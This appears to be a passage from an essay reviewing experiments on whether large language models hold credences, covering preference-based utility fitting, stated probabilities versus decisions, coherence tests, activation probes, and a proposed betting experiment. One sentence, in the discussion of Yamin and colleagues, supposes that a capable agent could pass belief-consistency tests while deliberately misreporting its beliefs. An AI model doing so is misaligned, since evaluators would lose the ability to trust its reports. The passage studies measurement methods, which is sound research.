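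Mazeika and colleagues also used "implicit lotteries", in which the models had to work out the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by the probability that the candidate wins if a Democrat does. The errors were again smaller in more capable models. Calculating the average requires probabilities for the candidates, so the result shows that the models' choices roughly fit one set of probabilities, but not that other sets would fit worse.

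The same data could be used to solve for a credence. Suppose only two Democrats could win, with utilities of 6 and 2, and "a Democrat wins" has a utility of 5. By Jeffrey's formula for desirability, the model's credence in the first candidate, given that a Democrat wins, is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences alone may fit several sets of probabilities, but lotteries with stated chances remove that freedom by fixing the utility scale. The result would therefore be evidence about ratios of credence. However, Mazeika and colleagues used the lotteries to test whether models maximise expected utility, and didn't report credences obtained this way.

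### Wording and option order

If a model's answers depend on how we label the options, its choices may not reflect preferences at all. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software engineering tasks. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these conditions. This supports the view that the order of the utilities is stable, and the gaps between them roughly stable, for these two models from 2024.

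The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no strong preference between two outcomes, it tended to choose the one labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. They point out that the utilities predict new choices better if we average over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split.

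This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model might slightly prefer one outcome but have a stronger habit of answering "A". Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too, by removing the effect of the habit. A 50–50 split caused by a habit is not a tie, which matters for identifying credences because exact ties can fix numbers that strict comparisons leave open.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

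Most researchers who want a language model's credence ask the model for it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that the same choice fits different losses if we assume different probabilities. The paper therefore uses the model's stated probability as a stand-in for its belief when inferring its values. This works only if the stated probability is the one that guides the model's decisions.

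In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this. Their only assumption about what the models value was that the value of an action depends only on the action and the true state. They gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They used four medical tasks, with 200 patients in each.

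Their first test is whether the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the effect was often small. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict the disease reduced the error by an average of 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

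The second test is whether higher stated probabilities shift decisions towards the actions that are better if the patient is ill. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests exactly when its behaviour fits that of some roughly rational decision-maker whose credences are the stated probabilities. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

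Even perfect results on both tests would show only that a model's reports rank patients in the same order as its credences. A model that always reported the square of its credence, such as 0.49 for a credence of 0.7, would get the same results, because both tests depend only on which patients receive the same report and how the reports rank them.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, went further by varying the stakes. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf. For each case they asked 16 questions. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rough judgement of likelihood, and 13 for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in three equivalent forms:

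- act if the probability of the event is above a given threshold
- act given that a missed case costs a certain number of times as much as a false alarm
- accept a bet that wins 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event occurs and loses 1 point if it doesn't

An agent that maximises expected points would take the four bets at credences above 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5% respectively, so these were also the thresholds in the first form.

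Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers to a case depend on a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1. The chance of acting rises with *z* according to a version of Luce's formula, and the reported probability varies around *z*. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. In the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

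This is strong evidence that one quantity guides many different answers. By itself, this evidence again supports only an ordering, because the reported probability sets the scale of *z*. Replacing *z* with its square and rewriting the formulas to match would give identical predictions.

The thresholds are more informative, because a model that reports the square of its credence would start to accept the 2-point bet at a reported probability of 11% instead of 33%. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder illustrate, switched close to the instructed thresholds in all three forms. This supports a ratio of credences, since an agent indifferent to the 2-point bet must give the event half the credence it gives to the event not occurring.

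The ratio depends on the assumptions that the model values 2 points twice as much as 1 and cares about nothing else in the bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder mention that risk aversion could explain this. Reports that overstate the credence would also raise the threshold for bets, and the bets alone don't show which explanation is right.

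A model may also write down "probability: 25%" and use that number to calculate whether to bet. Its reports and bets would then agree because it calculated the bets from the reported numbers. This is the unusual case in which an agent does calculate with a number, as numerical realists imagine. But the agreement would show only that the model can apply a formula to a number, not that the number guides its behaviour when it doesn't write one down.

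### Do the stated probabilities obey the rules of probability?

Other experiments compare stated probabilities only with one another. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and Griffiths combined GPT-4's judgements about related events into sums that should equal zero, and found that the sums deviated from zero systematically. GPT-4's answers also varied when they repeated the same question, in a pattern much like that of human judgements.

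Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure such errors in money. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it won't. An agent with these credences would pay 60p and 50p for two £1 tickets, one on each outcome, and lose 10p whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which was greater when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

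More recent models still differ widely in coherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven of them on the law of total probability. Under this law, for example, a credence in rain must equal the average of the credences in rain given each possible forecast, weighted by how likely each forecast is. The most and least coherent models differ by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent incoherence is specific to certain questions, is unrelated to how long the model reasons, and is a sign that the answer is wrong.

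Because these results involve no choices, they support neither an ordering nor ratios in the sense used here. A model could state coherent probabilities and ignore them when it bets, or bet coherently while stating incoherent ones. Yamin and colleagues included a test like the one in *Latent Coherence*, and the models that did well on their decision tests didn't necessarily do well on that one. Still, incoherence makes it harder to use stated numbers as a measure of credence. If a model's answers for an event and its negation add up to 1.1, they can't both be additive credences.

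### Which agent has the credence?

Two copies of a model given the same question may reason differently and reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

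Methods that infer credences from choice frequencies can go wrong when a language model's credence varies between runs. Suppose the model's reasoning leads it to a credence of 0.8 in an event in half of its runs and 0.4 in the other half. If we offer it a bet on the event at even odds many times, it will accept about half the time. If we treat this variation as noise around a fixed credence, we would infer that the model is indifferent and has a credence of 0.5. But it was not indifferent in any run, and its average credence was 0.6.

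It may also explain part of Yamin and colleagues' first result. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the decision may reflect reasoning that was absent from the conversation about the probability. A model's decisions could then seem to contain extra information even if the model reported every probability honestly.

### Do language models have credences?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make three claims. First, when researchers say that a model is 70% confident, they generally mean it literally, as a claim about the model that can be true or false. Second, it is plausible but unproven that models have credences at all. Third, even if models have credences, the usual experiments for measuring them may not track the truth, in which case most of the reported figures are false.

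Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly answers this last worry, because it compares many kinds of answer instead of trusting one. They describe *interpretationism*, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, successful prediction is enough to establish that a model has the credences attributed to it, but a realist like Elliott will still want to find an internal state that plays the role of a credence.

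Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a model's internal state as a belief. Roughly, the state should tend to match the facts (accuracy), fit together with the model's other beliefs (coherence), work the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use). Probabilities that a model merely recites might meet the first three criteria, but only the use criterion connects a representation with choice.

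### Looking inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple formula trained to predict something from these activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's utilities. In the larger models, these probes predicted preferences almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to choices.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for credences in a language model's internal representations of events. They trained a network to compress these representations into a few numbers, and required some of the numbers to obey rules of probability such as additivity. The resulting probabilities were more coherent than those in the model's written answers, and close to the true probabilities.

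Measurements like these could help when an agent's choices don't settle its credences. The downhearted surgeon's bets, for example, fit either even credences or a 2:1 credence in his wife's survival. If we could find a state inside an agent that responds to medical evidence but not to news about what money will buy, we could check which of the two descriptions it matches.

But nothing inside a model is labelled "credence", so we need a rule for linking activations to credences. Zhu and colleagues' rule requires additivity, which partly explains why their results are coherent. Yamin and colleagues point out that many probes learn from labelled examples of true and false statements, so it is hard to tell whether a probe's output reflects the model's belief or information from the labels. And if a probe can compute *p* from the activations, a slightly different formula can compute *p*², so being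 able to compute *p* doesn't show that *p* is the model's credence.

One way to justify a linking rule is to change the model's activations and see how its bets change. If a state represents a credence of 1/3, changing it to represent 2/3 should double the value the model places on every ticket on that event, whatever the prize. This would be stronger evidence for the rule than a probe's accuracy, but we have to measure the model's utilities before we can check whether the value has doubled.

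### A test for more than an ordering

We can use the game show contestants to design an experiment on ratios. Mia's credences of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 in doors *a*, *b* and *c* rank the doors in the same order as Nora's 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. We want to know whether a model's choices can show which set of credences is closer to its own.

First, we would measure the model's utilities for some prizes, using only lotteries with stated chances. The prizes could be outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list that have nothing to do with the doors. We would also use these lotteries to check for the weighting function that makes Nora's credences fit Mia's choices. That function leaves 1/2 unchanged, so lotteries with even chances would give the right utilities even if the model used it. We could detect the function by testing whether the model values a stated 3/8 chance of a prize only a third as much as the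 prize itself.

Next, we would give the model clues about where the car is, without stating any probabilities, and offer it tickets on which Mia and Nora disagree:

| Tickets | Choice with Mia's credences | Choice with Nora's credences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units on *a*, or 7 on *c* | *c* (7/6 against 6/6) | *a* (8/8 against 7/8) |
| 2 units on *b*, or 5 on *c* | *c* (5/6 against 4/6) | *b* (6/8 against 5/8) |
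| 5 units on *a*, or 7 on *b* | *a* (15/6 against 14/6) | *b* (21/8 against 20/8) |

The model's credences needn't match either woman's. We could vary the prizes to find the exchange rate at which it switches for each pair of doors. The three rates should be consistent with one another, as in Elliott's theorem. A model whose choices depended only on which door is more likely, or only on which prize is bigger, would have no such rates.

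This design depends less on the noise model than fitted utilities do. In both Thurstone's model and Luce's, the agent chooses the better ticket more than half the time, so we only need to find the prizes at which the frequency crosses 50%. With 100 answers, the standard error of that frequency is about 5 percentage points. We would have to show the tickets in both orders. We would also have to sample each set of answers from a single piece of reasoning, so that we don't mix copies with different credences. That reasoning shouldn't contain explicit probabilities, or we might only be testing the model's arithmetic.

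Finally, we would repeat the experiment with other kinds of prize, measuring their utilities separately. If the rates changed, the value of at least one kind of prize must depend on where the car is, as with the bets in dollars and euros. If the rates stayed the same, every prize could still be worth more when the car is behind door *b*, but this would be a strange coincidence if the prizes were unrelated. Consistent rates would therefore be good evidence that the model's credences have the ratios the rates imply, assuming that it maximises expected utility and treats its own credences like stated chances.

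No published experiment appears to have followed all these steps. Smolin and Wilder vary the stakes, but they tell the models what the points are worth instead of measuring it. Helzner (2026) comes closest, in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. He combines choices under uncertainty with lotteries whose chances are known, and proves that varied enough lotteries identify the utilities. But he tested this combination only on simulated choices. His data from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consist of about 300 choices in each condition, involving insurance claims and urns like Ellsberg's, without the lotteries. He uses these data to estimate how closely the models' choices follow expected utility. The data don't support an ordering or ratios of credence, because a change in beliefs can offset a change in utilities in the fitted model.

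Helzner's simulations also show that the first step could require many choices. When he replaced 25 of 50 uncertain choices with 25 lotteries, the range of plausible utilities narrowed by less than 1%. He hadn't chosen the lotteries to be informative, and suggests that comparing a sure middling prize with an even chance of the best and worst would work better.
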